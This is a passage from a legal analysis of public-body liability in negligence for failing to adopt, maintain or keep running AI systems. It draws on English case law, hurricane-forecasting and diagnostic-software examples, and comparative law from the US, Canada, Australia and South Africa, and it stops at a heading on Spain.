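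| Extra cancers found with the software | Total found | A missed patient's chance | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 92 | 12 in 20 (60%) | Yes |
| 10 | 90 | 10 in 20 (50%) | No |
| 6 | 86 | 6 in 20 (30%) | No |

The software must therefore find more than half of the cancers that the radiologists miss. If *r* is the share of cancers that radiologists find alone and *t* is the share they find with the software, the chance that the software would have found the patient's missed cancer is (*t* − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*). If radiologists find 80 per cent alone, they must find more than 90 per cent with the software.

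The formula works only if the software never causes radiologists to miss a cancer they would have found alone. Suppose it finds 12 of the 20 cancers they would have missed but leads them to dismiss four of the 80 they would have found. The total rises only from 80 to 88, so the formula gives a patient whose cancer was missed an eight in 20 chance, or 40 per cent, that the software would have found it. Her real chance is 12 in 20, or 60 per cent. She therefore needs evidence of the share of missed cancers that the software finds, because a published figure for the overall improvement may mislead the court.

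The all-or-nothing rule has odd results across a group. If the software finds 12 more cancers, all 20 missed patients can pass this stage, including the eight whose cancers it would also have missed. If it finds six more, none can pass on the statistics alone, although six would have been diagnosed earlier. A hospital could therefore ignore a modestly useful tool for years, harming six in every hundred patients with cancer, and none of them could prove it from these figures.

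In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords rejected an obvious solution, which was to pay each patient for the chance she lost. A patient who lost a 30 per cent chance would have received 30 per cent of full damages. Malcolm Gregg had a lump under his arm, which his doctor carelessly dismissed as harmless. It was cancer, and the mistake delayed his treatment by about nine months. The trial judge found that the delay had reduced his chance of surviving for ten years from 42 per cent to 25 per cent. Since his chance had been below half from the start, he could not prove that prompt treatment would have given him those ten years. By three votes to two, the Lords refused to compensate him for the reduced chance.

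Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought it irrational to award full damages to a patient who lost a 60 per cent chance of recovery but nothing to one who lost a 40 per cent chance. Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, said that changing the rule would mean abandoning a good deal of settled law and would have very large consequences for the health service and insurers. Lady Hale, also in the majority, pointed out that the change could hurt claimants too. A patient who lost a 60 per cent chance now gets full damages, but if the law compensated people for lost chances, a hospital could insist on paying her only 60 per cent.

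The Taskforce suggests that a materially increased risk of injury might be enough. That would help all 20 patients whose cancers were missed, even if the software would have found only six more cancers, but it would be hard to reconcile with *Gregg*. The Taskforce also discusses a test of whether the defendant materially contributed to the damage, but Mandagere explains that this test applies only where several wrongdoers contributed to the same harm. A patient whose hospital missed her cancer usually has only one wrongdoer to sue.

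### Running the old scan again

The patient may have better evidence than statistics, because hospitals keep scans. Mills & Reeve report that the Taskforce expects experts to fill some gaps in the evidence by experiment. An expert could run her old scan through the software to see whether it marks the tumour. If it does, she can show that she was one of the six and no longer has to rely on a 30 per cent chance. If it does not, she will probably lose, even if her statistical chance was 60 per cent.

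The expert would have to use the version the hospital could have bought at the time. A later version might find a tumour that the earlier one would have missed, and the supplier may no longer have a working copy of the earlier one. Clyde & Co warn that a claim over a failure to use AI may be hard to prove if nobody can reproduce what the system would have shown. This should be less of a problem with software that always gives the same answer to the same scan than with a chatbot whose answers depend on how a doctor phrases the question.

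A mark on the scan would have helped the patient only if somebody had acted on it, so the patient must also show that somebody would have. In *Bolitho*, the family likewise had to prove what would have happened if the doctor had come. If a radiologist says she would have dismissed the mark as a harmless shadow, the patient has to persuade the judge either that she would not have dismissed it or that doing so would have been negligent.

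Finally, the patient must show that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome. Finding more disease does not always change the outcome. NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and technology, considered software that helps doctors find polyps during a bowel examination. Pooled results for most of the products showed a statistically significant improvement in detection. But NICE's committee noted that if the software only found more small polyps, which are less likely to become cancerous, it might have very little effect on cancer rates. The clinical experts were also concerned that it might not help detect another type of growth that can cause cancer.

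A patient could therefore prove that the software would have found her tumour and still lose for the same reason Mr Gregg did. If prompt treatment would have given her only a 42 per cent chance of a cure, the court would conclude that she probably would not have been cured anyway. She might still recover damages for a definite harm caused by the delay, such as extra pain or a more severe operation.

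### The better hurricane forecast

In weather forecasting, an AI system has outperformed a public body. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared Google DeepMind's hurricane model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, using figures compiled by a former branch chief at the Center. Up to 6 September 2026, the model's five-day predictions of where storms would go were as much as 30 per cent more accurate than the Center's. The model had also beaten the official forecasts at most time ranges in 2025. Its predictions of storm strength were only about as accurate as the official ones.

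Google DeepMind (2026) says the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. An extra day of warning matters a great deal to a town that has to evacuate.

The National Hurricane Center helped develop the DeepMind model, and *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the Center began using it in official forecasts in 2025. When Hurricane Isaias was approaching Florida, the Center explained in *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026) that its predicted track leaned towards the DeepMind model and a method that combines several models, because they had performed best that year. A realistic complaint would be that the Center gave the model too little weight, rather than that it ignored the model.

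To see how English law would treat a stronger complaint, suppose that a British forecasting agency left such a model entirely unused. A storm then kills a man in a town that the model had correctly placed in its path and the agency had not. (In the United States, his family would also have to get past an exception that protects the government's discretionary decisions.)

The agency did not cause the storm, and without its forecasts he would have had no official warning. It also did not assume responsibility for him by publishing a forecast for millions of people, because it did not deal with him individually in the way the ambulance service dealt with the patient in *Kent*. A court would almost certainly find that the agency owed him no duty of care, so his family's claim would fail without the court considering the model's 30 per cent advantage.

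The family would have a stronger claim over the forecast that the agency did publish. Perhaps the man had seen the AI forecast on a public website and was packing his car, but stayed because the agency said the storm would miss his town. He would then be worse off than if the agency had published nothing. That resembles the misleading information in *Darnley*, although Mr Darnley was already a patient and the receptionist spoke to him directly. A judge might hesitate to extend the duty to everyone who hears a weather forecast. This claim depends on what the agency told the public, so it would be the same if the agency had made its mistake with the best software available.

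If the family did establish a duty, they would have to show that competent forecasters would have followed the model. Lowry describes a good reason not to follow it completely. Computer models can shift a storm's predicted track sharply every six or 12 hours, and officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps changing. Human forecasters therefore adjust the track gradually, and the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency. DeepMind's model had much smaller errors than the official forecast for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, but its predictions shifted far more erratically at first.

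There were other reasons for caution. The Center's blended forecast predicted the strength of Isaias better than DeepMind's model did, and Meszaros quotes forecasters who are uneasy about relying on a model when they cannot tell why it is right or wrong. Choosing the right AI model was also hard. A European one predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but it predicted storm strength less accurately than a simple estimate based on past storms, so an agency that used it for every purpose would have made some of its forecasts worse. These reasons would probably satisfy *Bolitho* if the agency had used the DeepMind model as one source among several, but they would be much less convincing if it had refused to look at the model after two seasons of better results.

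It is easier to prove what an unused system would have shown about a storm than about a scan, because archives record what each model predicted at the time. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that the traditional models predicted Isaias would come ashore farther west and at least 24 hours later than it did. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the correct location. The family could use a record like that for the storm in their case instead of relying on the model's average performance. They would still have to prove that the agency would have changed its warning if it had used the model, and that the man would have left in time.

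## Can people sue when an AI system is left unmaintained or withdrawn?

A public body that neglects an AI system has already acted by installing it, so a claimant can describe the neglect as either careless action or a failure to help. English judges will usually treat it as a failure to help if the system merely stopped protecting the claimant. The House of Lords took this view in *Gorringe*, where a road marking had disappeared. The claim is stronger if the body kept using the neglected system in a way that hurt the claimant, or if someone gave up another form of protection because the system was there.

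### How a system goes out of date

An unmaintained model becomes less accurate because the cases it handles change, not because the software wears out as a road does. It would generally still treat a given case just as it would have on its first day.

Maintenance starts with monitoring, which means regularly comparing the system's output with what turned out to be true. Without monitoring, people may not notice that the system has become less accurate. If the system learned from data, engineers retrain it on newer data. If it follows written rules, someone has to rewrite them when the law or everyday language changes. Every system also needs security fixes as people discover weaknesses in the software.

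New Zealand's public accident insurer, ACC, uses simple rules that search accident descriptions for particular words. A claimant may write that she "collided with Flamingo", a brand of scooter, but a rule written before the scooters arrived won't include that name. Staff have to look for such terms by hand. If they stopped, the rules would identify fewer and fewer accidents, even though nobody had changed them.

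The right answer can also change while the input stays the same. If Parliament raises the amount that people on a benefit may earn, an income that once indicated an overpayment no longer does. A system that still uses the old limit will then flag people for overpayments when they have done nothing wrong.

### Paint, shrubs and water

One night in March 2019, Sebastian Braithwaite turned his motorcycle into a side street in south-east London and hit a kerb. Lewisham council had extended the pavement halfway across the mouth of the junction in about 2000 and put four wooden bollards on the extension. On his account, the bollards had rotted and the council had removed the stumps. The white lines had also faded. Measures such as new bollards with reflective strips would have cost no more than about £500.

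Braithwaite lost at trial and again on appeal to the High Court in *Sebastian Braithwaite v London Borough of Lewisham* (2025). Mr Justice Cotter followed *Gorringe* and held that the council's statutory duty to maintain the road did not include repainting the lines. Because the council had built the extension, it also had a common law duty not to create a real danger there. But the trial judge had found that a careful rider could see the kerb, and there was no record of a similar accident in 19 years. He had also found that better markings would not have helped, because Braithwaite was riding too fast and not paying attention. The council later moved a sign to make the kerb more obvious, but the trial judge did not treat this as proof that the old layout was a trap. On the same reasoning, retraining a model after an accident would not by itself prove that the old version was dangerous.

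Newham council lost a case about neglect in 2010. Barriers at a pedestrian crossing steered people into a pen in the middle of a busy road. The council had planted shrubs there and let them grow until they hid the traffic. A car hit Ms Yetkin as she left the pen. Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal finds council liable to pedestrian after failure to cut* reports that the council was liable even though she had crossed carelessly. Lady Justice Smith, whom the High Court quoted in Braithwaite's case, said planting shrubs that would block the view and then not trimming them was a negligent use of the council's powers.

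Lewisham's lines and bollards had made an existing hazard easier to see, while Newham's shrubs were themselves the hazard. The Court of Appeal has kept this kind of liability narrow. In 2018 it considered the case of a motorist who had pulled out of a minor road, seriously injured a cyclist and blamed overgrown roadside vegetation. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Council defeats Court of Appeal challenge over road accident and vegetation*, the judges refused to make landowners responsible for keeping drivers' views clear, because the cost could be serious and the practical gain very small.

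*Geddis v Bann Reservoir* (1878) is the classic case of a body that keeps using something it has neglected. An Act allowed the proprietors of an Irish reservoir to send water down a channel. They kept doing so without cleaning the channel, the water flooded Mr Geddis's land, and the House of Lords held them liable. Lord Blackburn remarked that a body may be liable for not making reasonable use of its powers. This later puzzled lawyers, because it seems to cover any unused power. In an Australian journal note of the late 1930s, C. W. Harris explained that the duty arises only when the body takes some positive step.

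Harris gave the repair of the Suffolk sea wall as an example of such a step, but the House of Lords soon afterwards held that the Suffolk board was not liable. For a body to be liable, its positive step must therefore also cause the danger. The reservoir's proprietors met this requirement because they sent the water that flooded Mr Geddis's land. The Suffolk board did not, because the floodwater came from the sea.

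An agency that keeps sending out demands from an outdated fraud model is much like the reservoir's proprietors. It could stop the harm by repairing the model or no longer using it. The people who receive the demands still have to overcome the usual bar on claims for purely financial loss. A council whose outdated model misses a child at risk is closer to Lewisham with its faded lines. An Act ordering the council to monitor its software would not by itself create a duty of care to the child. An unpatched system that lets a thief steal people's records is harder to classify, because the thief causes the harm but the public body collected the records and failed to secure them.

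### When people rely on the sign

A highway authority can be liable for the loss of road markings if drivers have come to depend on them. The House of Lords described two such cases in *Gorringe*. In *Bird v Pearce* (1979), an authority had painted warning lines wherever a side road met a particular main road. Road repairs obliterated the lines at one junction, and the authority provided no temporary warning. A car came out of the side road and hit a car on the main road, injuring a passenger in it. As between the two drivers, the one leaving the side road was 90 per cent to blame, but the Court of Appeal held the authority liable as well. Lord Justice Eveleigh said that once the authority had created "a pattern of traffic flow", drivers could be expected to rely on it to some extent.

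Four years later a Scottish judge dismissed a claim on very similar facts. In *Murray v Nicholls*, road works in Airdrie had almost erased the white lines at a junction, and months later the council had not repainted them. A driver went straight across into another car and died. Lord Stott accepted that such an accident was foreseeable. But nobody alleged that the old markings had influenced either driver, so the council had only failed to provide a warning.

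The decisions are consistent if the drivers in *Bird* relied on the pattern of lines. Lord Hoffmann doubted that they did, and called the idea that drivers on the main road expected lines on the side roads "a rather artificial assumption". Reliance would be more plausible if a warning system had contacted people directly. If a council's flood model had texted every household in a street before each flood for ten years, and an outdated address list then left one out, that family would reasonably take the silence to mean that they were safe.

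The leading American case on reliance involved a lighthouse that had gone out. On 1 October 1951 the tug *Navajo* ran aground on Chandeleur Island, near the mouth of the Mississippi, and sea water did $62,659.70 of damage to fertiliser on the barge it was towing. The claimants alleged that the Coast Guard had last checked the island's light on 7 September, missed a loose connection and not warned anyone that the light was out.

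In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the US Supreme Court held by five to four that the government would have to pay if the claimants proved that the Coast Guard had carelessly let a lighthouse light fail. A federal Act made the government liable as a private person would be. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Coast Guard "need not undertake the lighthouse service". But once it ran a light and led sailors to rely on it, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working, to find out if it failed, and then to repair it or warn people. The dissenting judges noted that the official list told navigators the light was "unwatched". That warning matters because it gave sailors less reason to trust the light.

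Frankfurter imagined a Coast Guard petty officer who runs over a pedestrian on his way to inspect the lighthouse. Once there, he trips over a wire and injures someone. He then forgets to check a connection, so the light fails and a ship runs aground. He also makes a spark that starts a fire and sinks a barge. Frankfurter saw no rational ground for compensating some of these victims and not others. English law supplies one, though he might not have found it convincing. The pedestrian, the person injured at the lighthouse and the barge owner would all have been unharmed if the Coast Guard had never run a light, but the owner of the grounded ship has to show that the failed light left him worse off than if there had never been one.

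Someone who relied on a public service may have a claim when it fails, because reliance can turn a failure to help into making matters worse. If there had never been a light on Chandeleur Island, the master of the *Navajo* would have known that he had to find his own way and might have stayed farther out. However, *Indian Towing* does not bind English judges, and Lord Wilberforce relied on the lighthouse principle in *Anns*, which the House of Lords later overruled.

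American courts have also limited it. A government weather buoy on Georges Bank, a fishing ground off New England, had been working only intermittently when a storm killed several fishermen. The magazine WeatherWise reports that the trial court awarded $1.25 million to Honour Brown, the widow of one of the fishermen, and two other plaintiffs. The court reasoned that because the fishermen relied on the government's forecasting system, the government had to keep it working properly.

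In *Honour Brown v. United States* (1986), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the award. It relied on its own earlier decision, which had explained that a failed lighthouse creates liability because sailors have seen it on their charts and are misled. How much help to provide was up to the government. One of the judges, Pettine, found the trial judge's opinion "well-reasoned" but felt bound to join the reversal because the earlier decision did not let a court judge whether a government service was "effective" or "adequate".

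The buoy is the closer parallel to an AI system, since it supplied data for a prediction. The distinction between the buoy and the lighthouse is weak, because a bad forecast can also send a boat into danger. But sailors expect a light where their chart marks one, while they know a forecast is only a best guess. A police force that tells the public its model checks every emergency call within a minute therefore gives them something more definite to rely on than one that says only that it uses AI.

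### A hundred urgent calls

A falling accuracy rate does not by itself show that anyone is worse off. Suppose a police force receives 100 urgent calls, and its staff, working alone, would rank 80 correctly. A new model ranks 92 correctly, but nobody maintains it, and its score falls to 85 and later to 72. The table shows how many correct rankings the force has gained or lost against each baseline.

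| Baseline | Model at 92 | Model at 85 | Model at 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No police service (0 correct) | +92 | +85 | +72 |
| Staff alone (80 correct) | +12 | +5 | −8 |
| Model at launch (92 correct) | 0 | −7 | −20 |
| Model properly kept up (92 correct) | 0 | −7 | −20 |

The last two rows match only because the example assumes that maintenance would have kept the score at 92. If the calls had changed so that even a well-maintained model could rank only 88 correctly, a model scoring 85 would be seven points below its launch score, but neglect would account for only three of those points.

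Under *Tindall*, the baseline is what would have happened if the police had never begun the activity. If the activity is responding to emergency calls, the model is compared with having no police service, and even at 72 it has not made matters worse. If the activity is ranking calls by computer, the model is compared with the staff, and at 72 the force has done harm overall. The last two rows of the table compare the caller's position with the help she once had or should have had, which *Tindall* does not allow under either definition of the activity.

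The totals also don't show how individual callers fare. At launch, the model might correctly rank 75 of the 80 calls that staff would have got right and 17 of the 20 that they would have got wrong. It would then get 92 right in total, but five callers would receive a wrong ranking when staff would have given them the right one. That number could be anywhere from zero to eight, depending on how many of the model's mistakes are on calls that staff would also have got wrong. When the model gets 85 right, the number could be anywhere from zero to 15. When it gets 72 right, the number must be at least eight, because the model makes 28 mistakes and staff would have made only 20.

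If the activity is ranking calls by computer, those five callers are worse off from the first day, when the model is at its best. They would probably still lose in court, because a force that switches to a well-tested and more accurate method has not been careless. A caller has a better case once the score reaches 72, since a careful force would have noticed and repaired the model or gone back to staff.

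When the model ranks 85 callers in 100 correctly, the force is still doing better than its staff would, so a caller would have to argue that it was careless not to do better still. She would also struggle to prove that maintenance would have helped her. A maintained model would have correctly ranked seven of the 15 callers ranked wrongly, so the chance that it would have helped any one of them is 47 per cent. If accuracy had fallen to 72 in 100, it would have correctly ranked 20 of the 28, or 71 per cent. As with the cancer scans, these figures assume that the maintained model ranks correctly every caller that the unmaintained one does. She might have a stronger case if she ran her own call through an updated version, provided an expert could show what a properly maintained model would have looked like at the time.

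An English court would probably treat the whole police response as the activity, so none of these callers could sue. In *Michael* a person gave the call too low a priority and the police owed no duty of care. It would be odd if the same mistake created a duty because a computer made it. The argument for the narrower activity is that the force changed its method and left some callers worse off, but that would let people sue over almost any reorganisation of a public service that left someone with worse help than before.

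Judges have disagreed about this sort of boundary before. In a 1936 Australian case, a man put his foot in a hole left by a broken drain beside a road. The road board was not liable for failing to repair the road, so the result depended on whether the drain was part of the road. T. A. Pyman's *Legal Liability of Highway Authorities* describes the three judgments. Mr Justice McTiernan thought the drain was an artificial structure and not part of the road. Chief Justice Latham and Sir Owen Dixon instead asked in what capacity the board had laid it. Latham thought it served for general drainage as well as for the road, and held the board liable. Dixon thought it was simply part of the road, and would not have held the board liable. A call-ranking model could likewise be either part of the police service or a separate thing that the police installed in it.

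The distinction between acting and failing to act matters much less when an ambulance service already owes a patient a duty of care, as in *Kent v Griffiths*. The patient can compare what the service did with what a careful service would have done, which may include keeping its AI model up to date.

### When the old service has gone

A police force that buys a ranking model may dismiss the staff who did the work before. If the model then fails, nobody is left to take over. A caller might argue that the model displaced the staff, just as the arrival of the police on the A413 displaced Mr Kendall.

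The argument probably fails because the call handlers were the force's own staff. Leggatt and Burrows treated the Navy as an outside rescuer in the helicopter case because it was legally separate from the coastguard. A private company that supplied the call handlers would also be legally separate from the force, but the handlers would have answered calls only because the force paid for them, so they would not have been there if the force had done nothing.

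The position is different when a government system displaces a rival service. Suppose a charity runs a night line for people whose former partners have threatened them, and sends a volunteer to anyone in immediate danger. It closes because the police model seems to do the job better. The charity was an outside source of help, so a caller could say she is worse off than if the police had never offered their service. She would have to prove that the police knew, or ought to have known, that their system had discouraged the charity from continuing. A letter from the charity explaining why it was closing would be good evidence.

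She would not have to show that the police were careless when they launched the model, because under *Tindall* the carelessness can come later. The police may have been careless to let the model become inaccurate after the charity had gone, even if it was accurate and sensible to use at launch.

The caller's main difficulty would be proving that the charity would have helped her. Mrs Tindall had the same difficulty with her argument about the fire crew. If the charity closed ten years ago, the caller would have to persuade a judge that it would still have had the money and volunteers. The longer a public system has been running, the harder it is to say what would have existed without it.

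The principle as Leggatt and Burrows stated it also concerns physical injury. If a welfare advice centre closes because a government chatbot has replaced it, people who lose benefits through the chatbot's outdated answers would have to persuade a court to extend the principle to financial loss.

### Switching a system off

Deliberately withdrawing a system may not be enough to create a duty of care, since the police deliberately took away their sign on the A413 and that created none. Leggatt and Burrows mentioned a similar earlier case, in which police found diesel on a road, stopped to help the driver whose car had leaked it, and left without warning other traffic. Another driver skidded on the diesel, hit a lorry and was killed. The police owed her no duty of care because they had not created the danger.

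Suppose a city uses microphones to detect gunshots and alert the police, then ends the contract to save money. A few weeks later someone shoots a woman in an empty street, and the police arrive too late to save her. Under English law her family would lose a lawsuit against the city, because she was no worse off than if the city had never installed the microphones. The judge would not need to decide whether the microphones had worked well or whether ending the contract was wise.

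The family would have a better claim if neighbours heard the shots but left it to the microphones to alert the police, because nobody had told them that the city had switched the microphones off. If those neighbours had always rung the police before the microphones were installed, the woman would have been better off had the city never had the system. Her family would still have to prove that the city ought to have known that residents had stopped ringing. Police records might show this, if calls about gunfire had fallen sharply after the microphones were installed.

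The city could largely protect itself by announcing the withdrawal date in advance, so that residents knew they had to start ringing again. Frankfurter allowed the Coast Guard a similar choice between repairing the light and warning sailors that it was out. But a warning is of little use to people who cannot get their old protection back, such as callers whose charity night line has already closed when the police withdraw their model.

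A hospital has to be more careful, because it owes its patients a duty of care whether or not it uses AI. Withdrawing a diagnostic tool that has become unreliable may be what a careful hospital would do, and patients would find it easier to criticise a hospital that knew of the problem and kept using the tool. But the hospital must also deal with the work the tool has already done. If the tool sorted scans by urgency, its mistakes may have left some patients at the bottom of the queue, and they will stay there after it is switched off unless someone looks at their scans again.

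## Do other legal systems also spare the state that fails to act?

Many do, though not always for the same reason as English law. English judges ask whether a public body made matters worse. Canadian judges, and American judges hearing claims against the federal government, ask whether officials were making policy or merely carrying it out, much as Lord Wilberforce did in *Anns*. But in South Africa and Spain, victims have won damages for inaction alone.

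Suppose a police force uses software to rate the risk that a woman's former partner will attack her again. Nobody has updated the software for three years. It rates her risk as low, the police do little, and he kills her. In England her family would normally lose if they sued the police. So would the family of a woman killed in the same way where the police had never bought such software.

### The United States: a duty to everyone and to no one

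Joshua DeShaney was four when his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. Social workers in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, had received complaints about the father and had reason to believe them. They had once taken Joshua into temporary custody, then returned him to his father. Joshua and his mother sued under a federal statute that allows damages for breaches of constitutional rights, arguing that the county had deprived Joshua of liberty without due process.

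Joshua and his mother lost six to three in *DeShaney v. Winnebago Cty. Soc. Servs. Dept*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1989. Chief Justice Rehnquist held that the due process clause limits what the state may do to people and does not oblige it to protect them from one another. He added that returning Joshua to his father had left him no worse off than if the county had never acted. The UK Supreme Court made the same comparison in *Tindall* 35 years later.

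Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Wisconsin sent every report of child abuse to the county's social services department. A neighbour or doctor who reported abuse would naturally think the department was dealing with it. If the department then did nothing, he argued, the state had cut the child off from other help. His argument resembles the one about Mr Kendall on the A413, and it would fit a case in which everyone sends their warnings to a single AI system.

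*DeShaney* concerned the federal constitution, so states remain free to allow negligence claims. Many of them restrict such claims through the public duty doctrine, under which a duty to the public at large is not a duty to any particular person. In *Warren v District of Columbia* (1981), two women heard intruders attacking their housemate downstairs and rang the police. Officers came, knocked and left. The women rang again and were told that help was on its way, but nobody came. They thought the police had arrived and called out to their housemate, and the intruders found them. The court held that the police had owed them no duty. An English judge who followed *Kent v Griffiths* might well have decided otherwise.

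The doctrine has an exception for a special relationship between the public body and the victim. In New York, the victim must usually have had direct contact with officials and justifiably relied on their promise to act. In the police example, the family's best evidence there would be an officer's assurance to the woman that the police would protect her. A low score would not help, because she never saw it and so could not have relied on it. Some states have abandoned the doctrine.

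### The United States: choices of policy

The federal government is liable for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which the fertiliser's owners sued under in *Indian Towing*. But the Act has a large exception for discretionary functions. The exception covers both using a discretion and failing to use one, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), judges first ask whether the official had a choice, and then whether policy considerations influenced that choice.

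In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the government's defence failed at the first step. A baby had caught polio from a vaccine that federal regulators had licensed and released. His family alleged that the regulators had broken mandatory testing rules, which officials have no discretion to break. LSU Law's *Ministerial Tasks* contrasts this with an earlier case about aircraft safety, in which the government was not liable because the law let the agency decide how best to inspect aircraft with the resources it had.

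The second step favours the government more. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), a shareholder complained that federal regulators had carelessly intervened in the daily business of a failing savings bank. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the exception can cover operational and management decisions too, and that a judge should ask whether a decision was open to policy analysis, not what the official had in mind. A government lawyer can therefore offer a policy reason that nobody considered at the time.

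The exception covers harmful actions as well as failures to help. It could defeat a claim by an American injured by a federal agency's badly designed software, but an English claimant with the same injury would not face this defence.

If a federal agency decides not to buy an AI system, the exception will almost certainly apply. Neglect of an existing system is less predictable:

- A regulation requires staff to test the model every year, and they skip the test. They had no choice, so the exception does not apply.
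- A manager postpones the test because she would rather spend the money on investigators. The exception probably applies.
- A technician forgets the test. The result may depend on the court. In 2000 a federal appeals court considered a prisoner's claim that a worn cable had snapped on a prison exercise machine. It held that the exception would not protect an inspector who was merely lazy or inattentive.

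Even when the exception does not apply, the claimant must show that a private person would have been liable under state law. But a binding rule matters more than the council's inspection procedures did in *Sintes*, so American agencies have a reason to write their maintenance rules as advice.

### Canada: the snowbank in Nelson

After heavy snow in January 2015, crews ploughed a street in Nelson, British Columbia, and left a snowbank along the kerb. Taryn Joy Marchi parked, tried to walk over it to the pavement and seriously injured her leg. According to *Case in Brief* (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada's summary of *Nelson v Marchi*, the city argued that its snow-clearing decisions were "core policy decisions", for which nobody can sue in negligence. This immunity is meant to keep judges from remaking choices that belong to elected governments.

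The court rejected the city's argument and sent the case back for a new trial. Foster and Company, a law firm, sets out the four factors the court used. The table applies them to the snowbank and to two ways a government might stop updating a model.

| Factor | Nelson's snowbank | An engineer lets updates lapse | Ministers stop paying for updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A supervisor who could not change the method | A technical employee | Elected politicians |
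| How they decided | No sign that anyone had weighed up the method | Nobody considered it | They debated the risks and costs |
| Budget | Day-to-day spending | Little or no bearing | A choice between public programmes |
| Objective criteria | A judge can assess the method by ordinary standards of care | A judge can compare error rates and maintenance schedules | The decision rests on which programme matters more |

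The engineer's neglect would not be core policy, but the ministers' decision probably would be. A department head who postpones an update for a year to stay within her budget is harder to classify. The Canadian judges distinguished between dividing money among departments and everyday budgeting by individual employees, and her decision has features of both. A decision never to adopt a system will more often come from senior people who have compared the system with other uses of the money, so the decision is more likely to be immune.

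*Nelson* does not show that Canada is more willing to compensate inaction, because the crews had made the snowbank themselves. An English court would probably have found a duty of care too, as one did over Canterbury's heap of stones. *Just v British Columbia* (1989) is better evidence. A boulder fell from a slope onto a car, killing a girl and injuring her father. The province had not dislodged the boulder, but the Supreme Court of Canada held that it owed road users a duty of care in how it inspected the slope. In 1998 an Ontario judge also ordered the Toronto police to compensate a woman attacked by a serial rapist. The police had chosen not to warn women in her area.

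A public body that loses the immunity is not automatically liable. As Lerners' *Policy vs Operational Round 2* explains, the city also disputed whether it had been careless and whether its carelessness had caused the injury. In the police example, the family would have to show that the police had a close enough relationship with the woman, and that a newer version of the software would probably have saved her.

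### Australia: many features and a limited budget

In *Pyrenees Shire Council v Day* (1998), a council inspector had found a shop's fireplace dangerous. The council wrote to tell the occupants not to use it but never followed up. New tenants lit a fire, which destroyed the shop and damaged the building next door. The High Court of Australia held the council liable, although it had not built the fireplace and had only failed to use its powers. English judges had taken the opposite approach in *Stovin v Wise* two years earlier.

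Australian judges decide new kinds of case by weighing "salient features". A leading judgment lists 17 of them, including the defendant's control over the danger and the claimant's vulnerability. The result can be hard to predict. In a case described in Mondaq's *Duty of care and the salient features test*, a company called Makawe sued a council, and the court found the features "quite finely balanced" but held that the council had owed no duty of care.

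In the police example, the family would stress that the police knew about this particular woman and had the power to protect her. The council in *Pyrenees* likewise knew about one particular fireplace. The family's case would be much weaker if the woman had never contacted the police.

Parliaments in several Australian states have since given public bodies more protection. New South Wales' *Civil Liability Act 2002 No 22* (2002) contains three provisions that matter for AI.

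Section 42 of the *Civil Liability Act 2002* (AustLII, 2002) requires judges to consider the resources a public body reasonably had available, and prevents claimants from challenging how the body generally allocated them. A family could still argue that the police had money for software updates and carelessly failed to install them, but not that the police should have spent less on patrol cars and more on software.

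Section 43A concerns powers that ordinary people do not have, such as a power to remove a child from home. It applies the same test whether a public body uses such a power badly or does not use it, as the text in Mondaq's *Allianz Australia Insurance Limited v Roads and Traffic Authority* shows. The body is liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no authority with that power could properly think it reasonable. Anyone can update software, so ordinary carelessness might be enough in a claim about a missed update. Section 43A would probably apply to a claim that officials did not remove a child whom the software had identified.

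Section 44 protects a public body from liability for failing to regulate an activity, unless the claimant could have obtained a court order requiring it to act. A claimant must therefore have been entitled to such an order to get damages, whereas under the old rule a similar order, mandamus, was the alternative to damages.

These protections have limits. In September 2025 the state's Supreme Court heard a claim by building owners against a water corporation. Mondaq's *Washed away negligence or nuisance* reports that the corporation admitted a duty of care but relied on sections 42 and 43A. The judge held that the two sections apply to negligence but not to nuisance, a tort that protects people's use of their land (Govic, 2025, *Nuisance Liability Under the Civil Liability Act 2002 (NSW)*). The ruling would help a landowner if neglected software opened a sluice gate at the wrong time, but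 it would not help the family of a murdered woman.

### South Africa: what the community expects

South African law once treated inaction much as English law does. This changed in *Minister van Polisie v Ewels* (1975), after an off-duty police sergeant assaulted a man in a police station while other officers did nothing. The country's highest court held that failing to act is unlawful if the community's legal convictions require the defendant to compensate the victim. The other officers' inaction met that test.

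The constitution of the 1990s gave judges a further reason to hold the state liable. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Carmichele v Minister of Safety and Security and Another* (2001) concerned a woman whom Francois Coetzee attacked in August 1995 while he was awaiting trial for attempted rape. According to a summary of the case on the law reporting site swarb.co.uk, the police and the prosecutor had recommended bail despite his history of sexual violence, and Ms Carmichele said they had not properly informed the magistrate of the danger. Two courts dismissed her claim, but the Constitutional Court revived it because the constitution requires judges to develop the common law in keeping with the Bill of Rights. The state lost its final appeal in the Supreme Court of Appeal's *Minister of Safety and Security and Another v Carmichele* (2003).

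In *Minister of Safety and Security v Van Duivenboden* (2002), South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal held the police liable for failing to take steps to remove a man's guns. They had information that he was dangerous, and he later shot his neighbour. In *AK v Minister of Police* (2022), the country's Constitutional Court extended this liability to a careless search for a woman held captive by an attacker, and to the investigation afterwards. An English court would probably have rejected all these claims because someone else had committed the violence.

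The test is open-ended. In another 2002 judgment, the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa said that whether a legal duty exists depends on all the circumstances and the interplay of many factors. The family in the police example would have a realistic claim, since the police knew about the woman and already had the means to assess her risk better. If the police had never bought the software, a judge would have to consider what else they needed to spend the money on, and no decision settles how the judge would rule.

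### Spain: the woman rated at negligible risk

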